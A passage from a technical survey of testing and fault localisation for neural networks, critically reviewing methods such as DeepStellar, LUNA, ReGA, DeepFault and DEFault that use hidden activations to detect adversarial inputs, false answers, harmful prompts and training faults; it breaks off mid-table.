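- **Weighted transition coverage** weights each of these transitions, by default with its probability.

A test suite that contains only the run s1, s3 covers two of the three states and none of the three transitions. The step from s1 to s3 does not count toward coverage, because the transition criteria count only transitions seen in training and the boundary criterion counts only new states. A search guided by these criteria therefore would not keep an input merely because it makes an unseen transition between known states.

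### Detecting altered speech and digits

Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on two versions of Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech and on two small digit classifiers, named LSTM and GRU after their recurrent layers. The hidden states have 4,096 and 2,048 numbers in the two speech models and 128 in each digit classifier.

To detect adversarial examples, they compared each input with reference inputs that the network treats as having the same answer. For a digit, these were 50 training images with the predicted label. For a recording, they used a text-to-speech program's reading of the network's transcript. If an attack makes the network transcribe one sentence as another, the recording and the spoken transcript should produce different runs. A simple classifier then learned which average similarities indicate an attack.

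The speech experiment used 100 recordings, each altered to produce 11 different commands, which took 12 days on four graphics processors. The results below are for one speech model and for the LSTM digit classifier under the fast gradient sign attack. Each pair of AUROCs lists state similarity first, then transition similarity.

| Dimensions, intervals | Abstract states, speech | AUROC, speech | Abstract states, digits | AUROC, digits |
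|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 26 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 28 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| 3, 10 | 595 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 632 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 3, 20 | 3,811 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 3,806 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 3, 80 | 183,724 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 78,259 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| 6, 40 | 15,804,002 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 194,765 | 0.86 / 0.92 |

Du and colleagues write that DeepStellar detects 89% and 97% of the adversarial examples, but these figures are AUROCs, and each comes from the best of 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure. They describe no separate data for choosing the combination, so the figures are probably too high. They also didn't compare the recordings directly, although a program could distinguish a long sentence from a short spoken command by length alone, without using any hidden states.

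**Cell size.** The best grid for digits was useless for speech. An example with a one-dimensional hidden state shows why coarse and fine grids both fail. Suppose a correct training run has the values 0.12, 0.24 and 0.91, a failing run has 0.12, 0.45 and 0.91, and a new correct run has 0.13, 0.26 and 0.93.

- With two cells, one below 0.5 and one above, all three runs follow the same path.
- With five cells, the two correct runs follow the same path and the failing run has a different middle state.
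- With 100 cells, the new correct run shares no state with the training run, while the failing run shares two. The correct run now looks more suspicious.

On a very fine grid, most pairs of recordings presumably share no states. Their similarity is then 0 whether or not someone has altered them, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Probabilities also become unreliable. The finest speech model has 38.3 million different transitions for 15.8 million states, about 2.4 per state.

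### Generating tests for recurrent networks

Du and colleagues also compared coverage on two equally large sets of altered recordings, one adversarial and one with slight changes in speed, volume or noise. Adding the adversarial set to 100 ordinary recordings raised transition coverage from 23.5% to 44.0%, and adding the slightly altered set instead raised it to 37.9%. Most of the adversarial set's increase therefore came from adding altered recordings of any kind. State coverage was almost the same for both sets, at 74.1% and 74.5%.

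In the test-generation experiment, each search started from 100 correctly classified digits and ran for six hours. The search altered images at random and kept an altered image for further changes if it was still classified correctly and raised coverage. DeepTest, an older tool, used neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Du, Xie and colleagues write in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* that DeepTest always unrolls the network to a fixed number of steps.

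| Guide | Failing images, LSTM | Failing images, GRU | Transition coverage, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 87,596 | 69,777 | 53.4% |
| Transition coverage | 41,614 | 35,228 | 96.4% |
| None (random changes) | 2,219 | 19,738 | 73.9% |
| DeepTest | 300 | 244 | 26.2% |

The search guided by state coverage found 39 times as many failing images as random changes on one network and 3.5 times as many on the other. But final coverage does not reliably predict the number of failures. Random changes reached higher transition coverage than the state-guided search but found far fewer failing images. Part of the state-guided search's advantage may come from altering the same image repeatedly, as in Ren and colleagues' search for failing texts. It produced an average of 876 failing images per original digit, and many of these could have the same cause.

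### LUNA and the step to language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to language models, which also process sequences. Their hidden states are much larger. Llama-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers for every token. Even after reduction to ten dimensions, a grid with ten intervals per dimension has ten billion cells, most of them empty. LUNA therefore offers clustering as an alternative to the grid. With clustering, it keeps 512 to 2,048 dimensions and sorts the hidden states into 200 to 600 groups, so abstract states exist only where there are data.

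A model's answer can be fluent and still false, so a rare path is not enough to identify an error. Song and colleagues therefore give each abstract state a score, which they call its semantics. For questions of fact, the score is the average truthfulness of the labelled training answers that pass through the state. If eight true and two false answers pass through it, the score is 0.8. A new answer's score is the average of its states' scores. In one answer, which falsely claimed that water vapour is denser than air, the state at the word "denser" had a score of 0.01. For adversarial or restyled texts, LUNA averages the transition probabilities instead.

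Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings. The averages below include only the combinations for which normal and abnormal inputs differed significantly, so the average over all 180 may be lower.

| Task | Model | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Film reviews in an unusual style | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial texts | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 |
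| Adversarial texts | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Wrong programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Wrong programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Between 20% and 64% of the combinations passed the significance test, depending on the task, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The hidden states contain some information about errors, but a typical setting extracts little of it. The 0.90 is the best of many results on a benchmark with only 164 problems, and results on the similar MBPP benchmark were much lower. Song and colleagues suggest choosing settings by measures such as how closely the states' scores match the labels, but this requires labelled answers, and they based the advice on the same experiments.

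### Do the transitions help?

LUNA's score for false answers and wrong programs averages over states without using the transition probabilities. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the transitions in *PoLLMgraph*. They fitted one Markov chain to true answers and another to false ones, then compared how probable each chain makes a new answer's path through the states. They also tried a hidden Markov model, which assumes that unobserved conditions produce the abstract states. They tested four models with 13 billion weights each.

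| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Consistency of repeated samples | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Other methods that use activations | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Markov chain | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

The ordinary chain had at most a small advantage over repeated samples on HaluEval. The hidden Markov model did much better, although in LUNA the five best settings for every task used ordinary chains. When Zhu and colleagues trained the hidden Markov model on some categories of TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. It also failed to flag the false answer that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

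Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the information in the order of the states, but their formula doesn't support this explanation well. To classify an answer, they replace the probability of a condition given the previous condition with its probability given only the label, true or false. Shuffling the answer's abstract states would therefore leave the score essentially unchanged, although transitions do influence which conditions the model learns.

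In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) tested states and transitions separately on recognising harmful prompts. They criticise LUNA for needing hundreds to millions of states because it is meant to represent everything in the hidden states at once. ReGA takes one middle layer, finds the eight directions along which its activations vary most over a set of safe and harmful texts, and groups the activations along those directions into 32 states. A state's score is the share of safe texts in its group, and the transition probabilities are estimated from safe texts only.

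One prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Its last five states had scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the transitions between them had probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The scores and probabilities added up to 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA classified the prompt as unsafe.

Across six models with about 7 billion weights each, the average AUROC for detecting harmful prompts was 0.920 with states alone, 0.865 with transitions alone and 0.975 with both. This is the clearest evidence that transitions add information, though states alone reached 1.000 on Qwen. On prompts from other datasets, the threshold chosen for accuracy detected 87% of the harmful ones on average, but only 53% on Koala. A harmful prompt is not a model error, so these results don't show that transitions help to find wrong answers.

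**Reasoning steps as states.** More recent work often treats a whole step of written reasoning as one state. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups the steps into clusters and fits a Markov chain to the sequence of clusters. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) also clusters steps, using the similarities between the last-layer hidden states of each step's tokens, and interprets the clusters as functions such as framing the problem or checking a result. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that failed reasoning differs from successful reasoning in the order and timing of its states rather than in the strength of any single state. These patterns depend on the model and the type of failure, so a detector would probably need retraining for each model.

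### What a one-step chain forgets

Suppose the training runs are a→b→c and d→b→e. In the chain, b leads to c or e with probability 1/2 each. A new run a→b→e then looks as normal as a→b→c, although b never led to e after a in training.

In a recurrent network, this loss comes from the grid. The exact hidden state contains all the information the network has kept from earlier inputs, but two different hidden states can fall in the same cell. Transformers have a further problem, because attention lets each token draw on all earlier tokens, not only on the previous hidden state.

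A longer history helps. *PRISM* (2026) uses chains that depend on the last m states:

P(next state c after history u) = times c followed u / times u occurred

With m = 2, the history a, b has never led to e, so the new run stands out. But 600 abstract states have 360,000 possible pairs and 216 million possible triples, most of which the training data will never contain. LUNA tried histories of up to three steps, but only with its grids. *PRISM* keeps the number of combinations small by using four categories of reasoning step, which another language model assigns from the text. Its chain therefore needs no hidden states and would make a useful baseline for chains that do.

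Researchers can test whether one step of history is enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to the recorded actions of AI agents. It requires this test, and a check of how well the chain fits the data, before anyone relies on the chain's probabilities.

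## Locating suspicious neurons and paths in a trained network

LUNA scores an abstract state by the share of right and wrong answers that pass through it. Fault localisation applies a similar count to single neurons to find the part of the network that needs changing. These methods examine a trained network, whereas tools that diagnose training programs look for mistakes in the code or settings that produced it.

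### Counting active neurons in passing and failing runs

In ordinary software, spectrum-based fault localisation runs a test suite and records which statements each test executes. A statement is suspicious if failing tests often execute it and passing tests rarely do. Developers then read the code in order of suspicion until they find the bug. The method makes sense because a wrong statement can't affect a run that never reaches it. If one wrong statement causes all the failures, every failing test must therefore execute it.

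Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, transferred the method to neural networks. They treat a neuron as a statement, and an activation above a chosen threshold as its execution. For each hidden neuron, DeepFault counts four kinds of run:

- af: the neuron is active and the network's answer is wrong
- nf: the neuron is inactive and the answer is wrong
- ap: the neuron is active and the answer is right
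- np: the neuron is inactive and the answer is right

A formula turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. Two of the formulas that Eniser and colleagues took from software testing are Tarantula and Ochiai:

Tarantula = (af / (af + nf)) / (af / (af + nf) + ap / (ap + np))

Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) × (af + ap))

Suppose a test suite has 10 failing and 90 passing runs, and a neuron is active in 8 of the failing runs and 20 of the passing ones. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.222) = 0.78, and its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 28) = 0.48. The table compares it with two other neurons.

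| Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Both formulas rank the first neuron above the one that is always active. Tarantula gives the third neuron the highest possible score based on a single run, while Ochiai gives it a lower score because it was inactive in nine of the ten failures. DeepFault's third formula, D*, divides a power of af by ap + nf.

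The argument that justifies the method for software doesn't apply to neural networks, because a neuron can cause an error by staying inactive when it should be active. A neuron that is inactive in every failing run scores zero under all three formulas. In the copy of the example network with the wrong constant, the failing input (0, 0) activates no hidden neurons, so they all score zero. DeepFault also leaves out the output layer, which contains the fault in this example.

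### Turning suspicious neurons into adversarial examples

Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on three digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They did not insert any faults, so they had no list of defective neurons to compare with the ranking. They used an indirect test:

1. For each class, rank the hidden neurons and select the k most suspicious.
2. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
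3. Compute how each selected neuron's activation changes with each pixel, and average these gradients over the neurons.
4. Change the image in the average direction, by at most 10% of the range of each pixel.
5. Check whether the network still gives the right label.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen neurons, drawn from the layers in similar proportions. These are the shares of changed images that the digit classifiers got wrong:

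| Hidden layers | One neuron: Ochiai / random | Ten neurons: Ochiai / random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 30 | 84% / 41% | 80% / 25% |
| 6 layers of 25 | 80% / 51% | 77% / 14% |
| 8 layers of 20 | 90% / 61% | 87% / 13% |

The suspicious neurons did much better than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula also beat random selection in all three networks, but D* did not. Eniser and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are insufficiently trained and contribute to the network's errors.

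That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. Increasing the activation of one random neuron made the digit classifiers fail on 41% to 61% of the images, so causing failures this way doesn't show that a neuron is defective. The advantage of the suspicious neurons also has a simpler explanation. Suppose a classifier sometimes mistakes a 4 for a 9. The neurons that respond to 9s are active in many of the failing runs for the digit 4 and inactive in most of the passing ones, so they get high scores. Changing an image of a 4 to increase their activations pushes the network towards classifying it as a 9, even though these neurons may work well on real 9s.

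This could also explain why the difference grows with ten neurons. The gradients of unrelated neurons point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, while those of neurons that respond to the same wrong class tend to point in similar directions.

The same procedure can lead a tester to blame a sound neuron, as the original example network shows if we assume its labels are correct. For the input (0.8, 0.24), score A is 0.56 and score B is 0.54, so the label is A. Adding 0.03 to both numbers raises h3 from 0.04 to 0.10 and score B to 0.60, while score A stays at 0.56, so the label changes to B. This change isn't a fault, because h3 is supposed to count towards B and every network has some inputs close to the boundary between two labels. But a tester who assumes that such a small change can't alter the right answer would record a failure and blame h3.

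### Following paths through the network

A neuron can be active in many failing runs and still contribute little to the answers. NP-SBFL, the method in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore considers only neurons that matter to the decision. Like neuron path coverage, it finds them by dividing the class score backwards with layer-wise relevance propagation. Write a_j for the activation of neuron j and w_jk for the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer:

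relevance of j = Σ over k of (a_j × w_jk / Σ over i of a_i × w_ik) × relevance of k

If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives 0.6 from one neuron and 0.2 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion to their inputs. In each layer, the critical neurons are the smallest set whose relevances add up to more than 70% of the class score. If the class score is 2 and a layer's neurons have relevances of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two are critical.

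NP-SBFL then applies DeepFault's suspiciousness calculation to critical neurons and joins the k most suspicious neurons of each layer into a path. To test the path, it changes correctly classified images in stages, first to increase the activations in the earliest layer, then to increase those in later layers while trying to keep the earlier neurons active.

The published pseudocode may count failures incorrectly, because a correct run adds to a neuron's failing counts whenever the neuron is not critical in that run. If the program does the same, the scores mix real failures with correct answers in which the neuron played little part.

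The study reports a fault detection rate of 96.75% for NP-SBFL and 89.90% for DeepFault. The researchers generated images designed to activate the suspicious neurons, and the rate appears to be the share of the misclassified images among them that did so. A high rate therefore means that the generated images that fooled the network usually activated the intended neurons. It does not mean that a method found a high share of known defects, because the study has no networks with known defects.

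The study also gives another definition, the number of failed tests divided by the total number of tests, but this doesn't fit its results. For one digit classifier, the reported rate is 94.16%, although the network classified 47.52% of the generated images correctly.

Both headline figures are averages over six networks and three values of k, and each uses the formula that suited the method best. Averaging the published results for the same formula gives a different picture:

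| Formula | NP-SBFL | DeepFault |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 96.8% | 34.4% |
| Ochiai | 60.8% | 89.9% |

The rate also depends heavily on k. With k = 10 on the digit classifiers, whose hidden layers have only 20 to 30 neurons, every method reached at least 99.9% with every formula. When a third to a half of a layer's neurons count as suspicious, almost any image will activate some of those neurons.

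NP-SBFL did produce more misclassified images. With Tarantula and k = 50, the largest CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 31% of NP-SBFL's images and 86% of DeepFault's. But the methods used different settings. On the digits, NP-SBFL changed the most affected pixel by about 17 to 18% of its range on average, compared with 10% for DeepFault, and larger changes make errors more likely. Even with equal changes, this comparison would measure which method generates better adversarial examples, and the earlier objection to blaming the neurons would still apply.

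### Tracing contributions back from an output

When an ordinary program crashes, a developer can use dynamic slicing to extract the statements that affected a particular value in that run, which are usually a small part of the program. In a neural network, almost every neuron affects every output to some extent, so a slice has to be based on how much each one contributes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a tool called NNSlicer:

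1. Run the training data through the network and store each neuron's mean activation.
2. Run the input of interest and compute how far each activation lies above or below its mean.
3. Start from the chosen output and work backwards, layer by layer, computing how much each earlier neuron contributed.
4. Drop the smallest contributions and keep the remaining neurons and connections as the slice.

For an earlier neuron i that feeds neuron n through a weight w, the contribution in step 3 is:

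contribution of i = contribution of n × (a_n − mean_n) × w × (a_i − mean_i)

Suppose neuron n has a contribution of 1 and an activation 0.5 above its mean. An earlier neuron that is 0.2 above its mean, with a weight of 2, contributes 1 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Another that is 0.1 below its mean, with a weight of 3, contributes 1 × 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.15. Because contributions from different operations have different scales, NNSlicer keeps only their signs, +1 and −1, and adds them up over all the routes to the output.

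Unlike relevance propagation, this method subtracts the mean. A neuron with the same high activation for every input therefore has zero contribution, though relevance propagation can assign it a large relevance. The slice can also include neurons that worked against the output.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether slices reveal adversarial examples. They trained a decision tree on the slices of 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 images to predict the label the network assigns. NNSlicer raises an alarm when the tree's prediction differs from the network's. Across 17 attacks, it detected all the adversarial examples, and 83% of its alarms were correct. An earlier path-based method also detected them all, but only 67% of its alarms were correct. The same kind of tree trained directly on activations detected 62% of the examples.

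If the test sets contained equal numbers of adversarial and normal images, a precision of 83% means that about one normal image in five caused an alarm. That would be far too many for monitoring a system that is rarely attacked. The calculation is also slow. A single image took 39 seconds on ResNet10 and more than nine minutes on ResNet18. Processing images in batches reduced this to 3.4 and 45 seconds per image, respectively.

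In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the connections that contributed least to a chosen group of classes. After they removed 55% of the weights, accuracy on the chosen classes was still about 80% without retraining, while accuracy on the other classes fell much further. This is direct evidence that the contributions identify connections that matter to particular outputs, but it doesn't show which connections are wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest that masking or adjusting the neurons critical for errors might improve accuracy.

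### Grouping failing images by likely cause

A developer can learn little from a ranking of neurons about what kind of input causes trouble. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) start from the failing images and sort them into groups that may share a cause. They developed their method, HUDD, for car components such as a system that recognises where a driver is looking.

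For each failing image, HUDD uses relevance propagation to produce a heatmap, which is a table of the relevance of every neuron in a layer. It measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps, then clusters the images by repeatedly merging the closest images and groups. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer whose clusters are most compact. In the experiments, between 506 and 5,371 failing images formed 11 to 20 clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

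The gaze classifier chooses among eight directions, such as top left and bottom centre. Fahmy and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated images of eyes, and their example clusters point to quite different problems:

- In two clusters, the pupil is barely visible, either because the simulator produced an unlikely head position or because the eye is closed.
- In two others, the gaze angle is close to the boundary between two directions, and the training set has too few such images.
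- In another, the eye is looking at the middle centre, a direction for which the classifier has no label.

Retraining can help with the boundary cases, but the last problem requires a new class, because adjusting existing neurons would not add a label that the network's designers left out. A method that always returns a list of suspicious neurons would mislead the developer in that case.

HUDD also selects new images for retraining. It estimates how many new images belong to each cluster and picks the closest ones:

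number selected = test set size × selection factor × error rate × cluster's share of the failing images

If a network fails on 10% of 10,000 test images and one cluster contains a fifth of those failures, HUDD uses the paper's selection factor of 0.3 to select 60 images for that cluster, which people then label. It then duplicates images from small clusters so that rare causes of failure get as much weight in training as common ones.

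Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD identified all the distinct root causes in their experiments with six networks, and that retraining improved accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points, more than the methods they compared it with. The root-cause result depends on people judging what the images in a cluster share, and a shared feature isn't necessarily the cause of the error.

If retraining with added images like those in a cluster removes the cluster's failures, and retraining with the same number of other images doesn't, the developer has good evidence that the training data lacked such images. This isn't evidence about any particular neuron, because retraining can change every weight.

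An engineer could find some of these causes without heatmaps. The simulator records the gaze angle of every image, so plotting errors against angle would show the failures near the boundaries. Heatmaps are more useful when nobody has recorded the relevant property or thought to look for it.

### Faults in controllers that act over time

A network that controls a machine makes a long series of decisions, and it is often impossible to tell whether an individual decision was right. For example, an adaptive cruise control network sets a car's acceleration, and the car may get too close to the one in front several seconds later.

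In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a whole simulated drive as one test. The test passes if the drive satisfies a formal rule, such as "the distance is always at least 10". Their tool, Tactical, finds when a violation begins and considers only activations before then. It counts passing and failing runs for each neuron and applies the same kinds of formula as DeepFault.

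The main question is when a neuron counts as active during a run. Tactical offers eight criteria:

- **Instant:** the activation is above a threshold, or among the k highest in its layer, at some moment.
- **Persistent:** one of these two conditions holds without a break for a set time.
- **Differential:** the activation rises or falls by more than a set amount within a set time, or rises or falls continuously for that time. These are four separate criteria.

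Suppose a neuron's activations, recorded once a second from second 0, are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is active under the instant criterion because of the 0.9, and under the persistent criterion with a duration of two seconds because of the last three values. If the car violates the distance rule at second 3, however, the last two values no longer count, and the neuron is inactive under the persistent criterion.

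This cut-off makes sense because activations after a violation can't have caused it, but it introduces a bias because Tactical examines passing runs to the end. A neuron that always becomes active after 30 seconds counts as active in every passing run and inactive in every run that fails earlier. It looks unsuspicious because the failing runs are cut off sooner. Comparing equally long sections of passing and failing runs would remove this difference.

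Tactical's evaluation is better designed than DeepFault's because the researchers inserted the faults, so they know which neurons a method should find. Lyu and colleagues created 3,504 faulty versions of controllers for four systems, including cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. They report that Tactical locates the inserted faults and does better than selecting neurons at random.

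Random selection is a weak baseline, but it can succeed fairly often in these networks because the controllers have only 15 to 60 hidden neurons. A random choice of five neurons from 15 has a one in three chance of including any given neuron. Inserted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, as the evidence on mutants in image classifiers suggests.

### Testing a suspicion by repair

A suspiciousness score measures the correlation between activity and failure. To find out whether a neuron or weight is responsible for the failures, a tester can change only that neuron or weight and rerun the tests. If the failures disappear and no new ones appear, this is evidence that it was responsible.

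Repair tools automate this search. CARE looks for neurons that cause the unwanted outputs and adjusts their parameters by particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Arachne works on individual weights. According to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, it selects weights by how strongly the error on the tests depends on them and how much they affect the output. It then searches for better values.

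Arachne's approach can be followed by hand on the small mutant of the example network that lacks the connection from h2 to score A. On a suite of six inputs, the mutant passes (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.5), and fails (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). The neuron h2 is active in all three failing runs and one of the three passing runs, so its Tarantula score is 0.75 and its Ochiai score is 0.87. The other two neurons score zero. But h2 computes what it should, and the fault is the missing connection after it.

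| Change to the mutant | Failures removed | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activation of h2 to 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Lower the constant in score B from 0.5 to −0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Raise the weight from h2 to score A from 0 to 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Lower the weight from h2 to score B from 0 to −1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Switching off h2 has no effect because h2 isn't connected to either score. A method that changes only activations would therefore rule out h2 and miss the fault. Changing the constant repairs all three failures but causes a new failure on (0.4, 0.5), so a tester who reran only the failing inputs would accept a bad repair.

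The third change restores the original network. The fourth also gives the original label for every possible input, because subtracting h2 from score B has the same effect on the comparison as adding it to score A, even though the fault is elsewhere. A successful repair therefore shows that changing a weight can correct the failures, but not that the fault was in that weight.

The suite also doesn't determine how large the repair should be, because the network passes all six tests with any weight from h2 to score A between about 0.84 and 5. With a weight of 2, however, the network labels (0.3, 0.6) as A when the correct label is B. Testers therefore need to check a repair on inputs that the search didn't use, including some that resemble the original failures and some that the network already handled correctly.

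Repair experiments on a large network also need a control, because a search that can adjust enough weights may remove the failures wherever those weights are. Similarly, increasing the activation of random neurons produced many adversarial examples. Lyu and colleagues report that the neurons Tactical selects can be used effectively to repair a controller. The strongest evidence for such a selection would be that the same search removes fewer failures, or causes more new ones, when given an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

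## Activation statistics of whole models: training mistakes and altered versions

A badly chosen learning rate affects every weight in a network, so a ranking of suspicious neurons will not reveal it. To find such faults, a developer can summarise activations over many inputs and judge the model as a whole. The developer can check these summaries for known signs of trouble during training, and afterwards compare the model's activations with those of another version that works correctly.

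### Signs of trouble during training

Each training step computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The calculation runs backwards through the network and depends on the neurons' activations, so recordings of activations and gradients can reveal why a network isn't learning.

**Dead neurons.** A ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so if it outputs zero for every training input, its weights stop changing. Suppose one oversized training step turns h3 in the example network from relu(x1 + x2 − 1) into relu(x1 + x2 − 3). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 − 3 is at most −1, so h3 is zero for every input and later steps can't revive it.

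**Saturation.** A sigmoid neuron turns its sum z into an activation a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. The slope of this function is a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a = 0.5 but about 0.01 when a = 0.99. A neuron whose activations are almost always close to 0 or 1 therefore learns very slowly.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** The effects of successive layers multiply. With connection weights of about 1, ten sigmoid layers shrink a gradient to at most a millionth of its size. If each of 20 layers triples the gradient, it grows by a factor of 3.5 billion. The numbers may then exceed what the computer can represent, and the program records infinity or "not a number".

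Diagnostic tools usually collect activation statistics through a callback, a function that the training software calls at fixed points, such as the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). In *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults*, Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz (2023) measure the share of neurons below an activity threshold, the share beyond an upper or lower limit, the average gradient size, and the ratio of gradient size to weight size in each layer. Their tool, Deep4Deep, passes these and other measurements to a recurrent network that predicts which of eight settings are wrong.

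A digit classifier with two faults illustrates the difficulty. Its loss function and its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, are both unsuitable. DeepDiagnosis, an older tool with fixed rules, stopped the training after about 38 seconds and suggested changing only the loss function. Deep4Deep identified both faults but took 49 minutes.

A symptom can also have more than one cause. Dead neurons can result from a high learning rate or from bad starting weights, and a sound network may contain a few. AutoTrainer, a tool described by Humbatova, Kim and colleagues in *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (2025), deals with this by trying repairs in a fixed order. After each repair, it trains the network for another epoch and checks whether the symptom has gone. This can fix a training run without revealing the original mistake.

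### Learning to recognise training faults

DeepFD replaces hand-written rules with classifiers trained on examples. Its developers took a set of correct programs, inserted up to five faults into each, trained the resulting models, and recorded their loss, accuracy, weights, gradients and activations. They condensed each recording into 160 numbers, such as variances and measures of asymmetry, and trained three kinds of classifier on them. To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it 20 times and reports every fault that at least one classifier predicts. The five types of fault it can report are a wrong loss function, optimiser, learning rate, activation function or number of epochs.

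Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a similar tool, DEFault. They collected 60 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, repaired them, and then inserted changes to produce 14,652 mutants. Some of these changes do no harm, so they trained each model 15 times and counted a mutant as faulty only if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's. This gave 9,855 faulty and 4,797 correct programs.

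DEFault records 23 measurements at every epoch. They cover loss and accuracy, weights, gradients, dead and saturated neurons, the learning rate, and the use of processors and memory. The diagnosis then has up to three stages:

1. One classifier decides whether the program is faulty.
2. Seven others decide which categories of fault it has: loss, optimiser, activation function, layers, starting weights, regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), or hyperparameters such as the learning rate.
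3. For a hyperparameter fault, four further classifiers look for the wrong setting. For a layer fault, DEFault examines the program's structure, for example the number of neurons in each layer.

| Programs | Detects a fault: DeepFD / DEFault | Names a correct category: DeepFD / DEFault |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants in the test set | 94% / 97% | 76% / 92% |
| 52 real programs | 90% / 94% | 52% / 63% |

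The drop on real programs suggests that the classifiers learned features of the mutants that real faults lack. Mutants of the same original program may also have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier. The scoring behind the 63% is lenient, because a diagnosis counts as correct if it names one of a program's several faults. The lead over DeepFD is 33 programs to 27.

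The experiments give little evidence of how much the activations contribute. Only three of the 23 measurements describe activations, and Jahan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only those three. When they removed all the measurements they had introduced, including hardware use and the learning rate, detection accuracy on the mutants fell from 97% to 93%. GPU memory use and the learning rate were particularly influential among the removed measurements. Memory use may depend on the machine and the size of the model as well as on a fault.

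Recording the training run clearly helps compared with reading the program. A classifier that saw only the program's structure was 62.5% accurate on the mutants, while calling every program in the test set faulty would have scored 62.7%.

Jahan and colleagues also tried DEFault on a faulty version of PixelCNN, a network that generates images. It had the wrong loss function, 10 training epochs instead of 75, and too few neurons and layers. Many of its neurons stayed at zero and its gradients were unusually small. DEFault identified all three fault categories, but it also reported a wrong optimiser, as DeepFD did. The wrong loss function had made training stall, as a bad optimiser also does.

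### Tracing wrong answers to the data or the design

The failing inputs of a finished network can also give clues about how its training went wrong. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Deep Neural Network Defects with Data Flow Analysis*, use them to distinguish three causes: missing training examples, wrong labels, and an unsuitable network structure. Their tool, DeepMorph, works as follows:

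1. Predict the class separately from each hidden layer, as NIC does.
2. Record how these predictions develop from layer to layer for the training inputs of each class.
3. Run the failing inputs and compare their predictions with these patterns.
4. Assign shares of the failures to the three causes and report the cause with the largest share.

Their short paper gives no rule for step 4, but one can guess at part of it. If an image of a 4 follows the usual pattern for a 9 through every layer, the training set may have contained 4s labelled 9. If the image follows no class's pattern, the training set may have lacked similar images.

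Gu and colleagues inserted each defect into two digit classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. DeepMorph gave the largest share to the right cause in all 12 cases:

| Inserted defect | LeNet, digits | AlexNet, digits | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed training examples | 76% | 82% | 69% | 77% |
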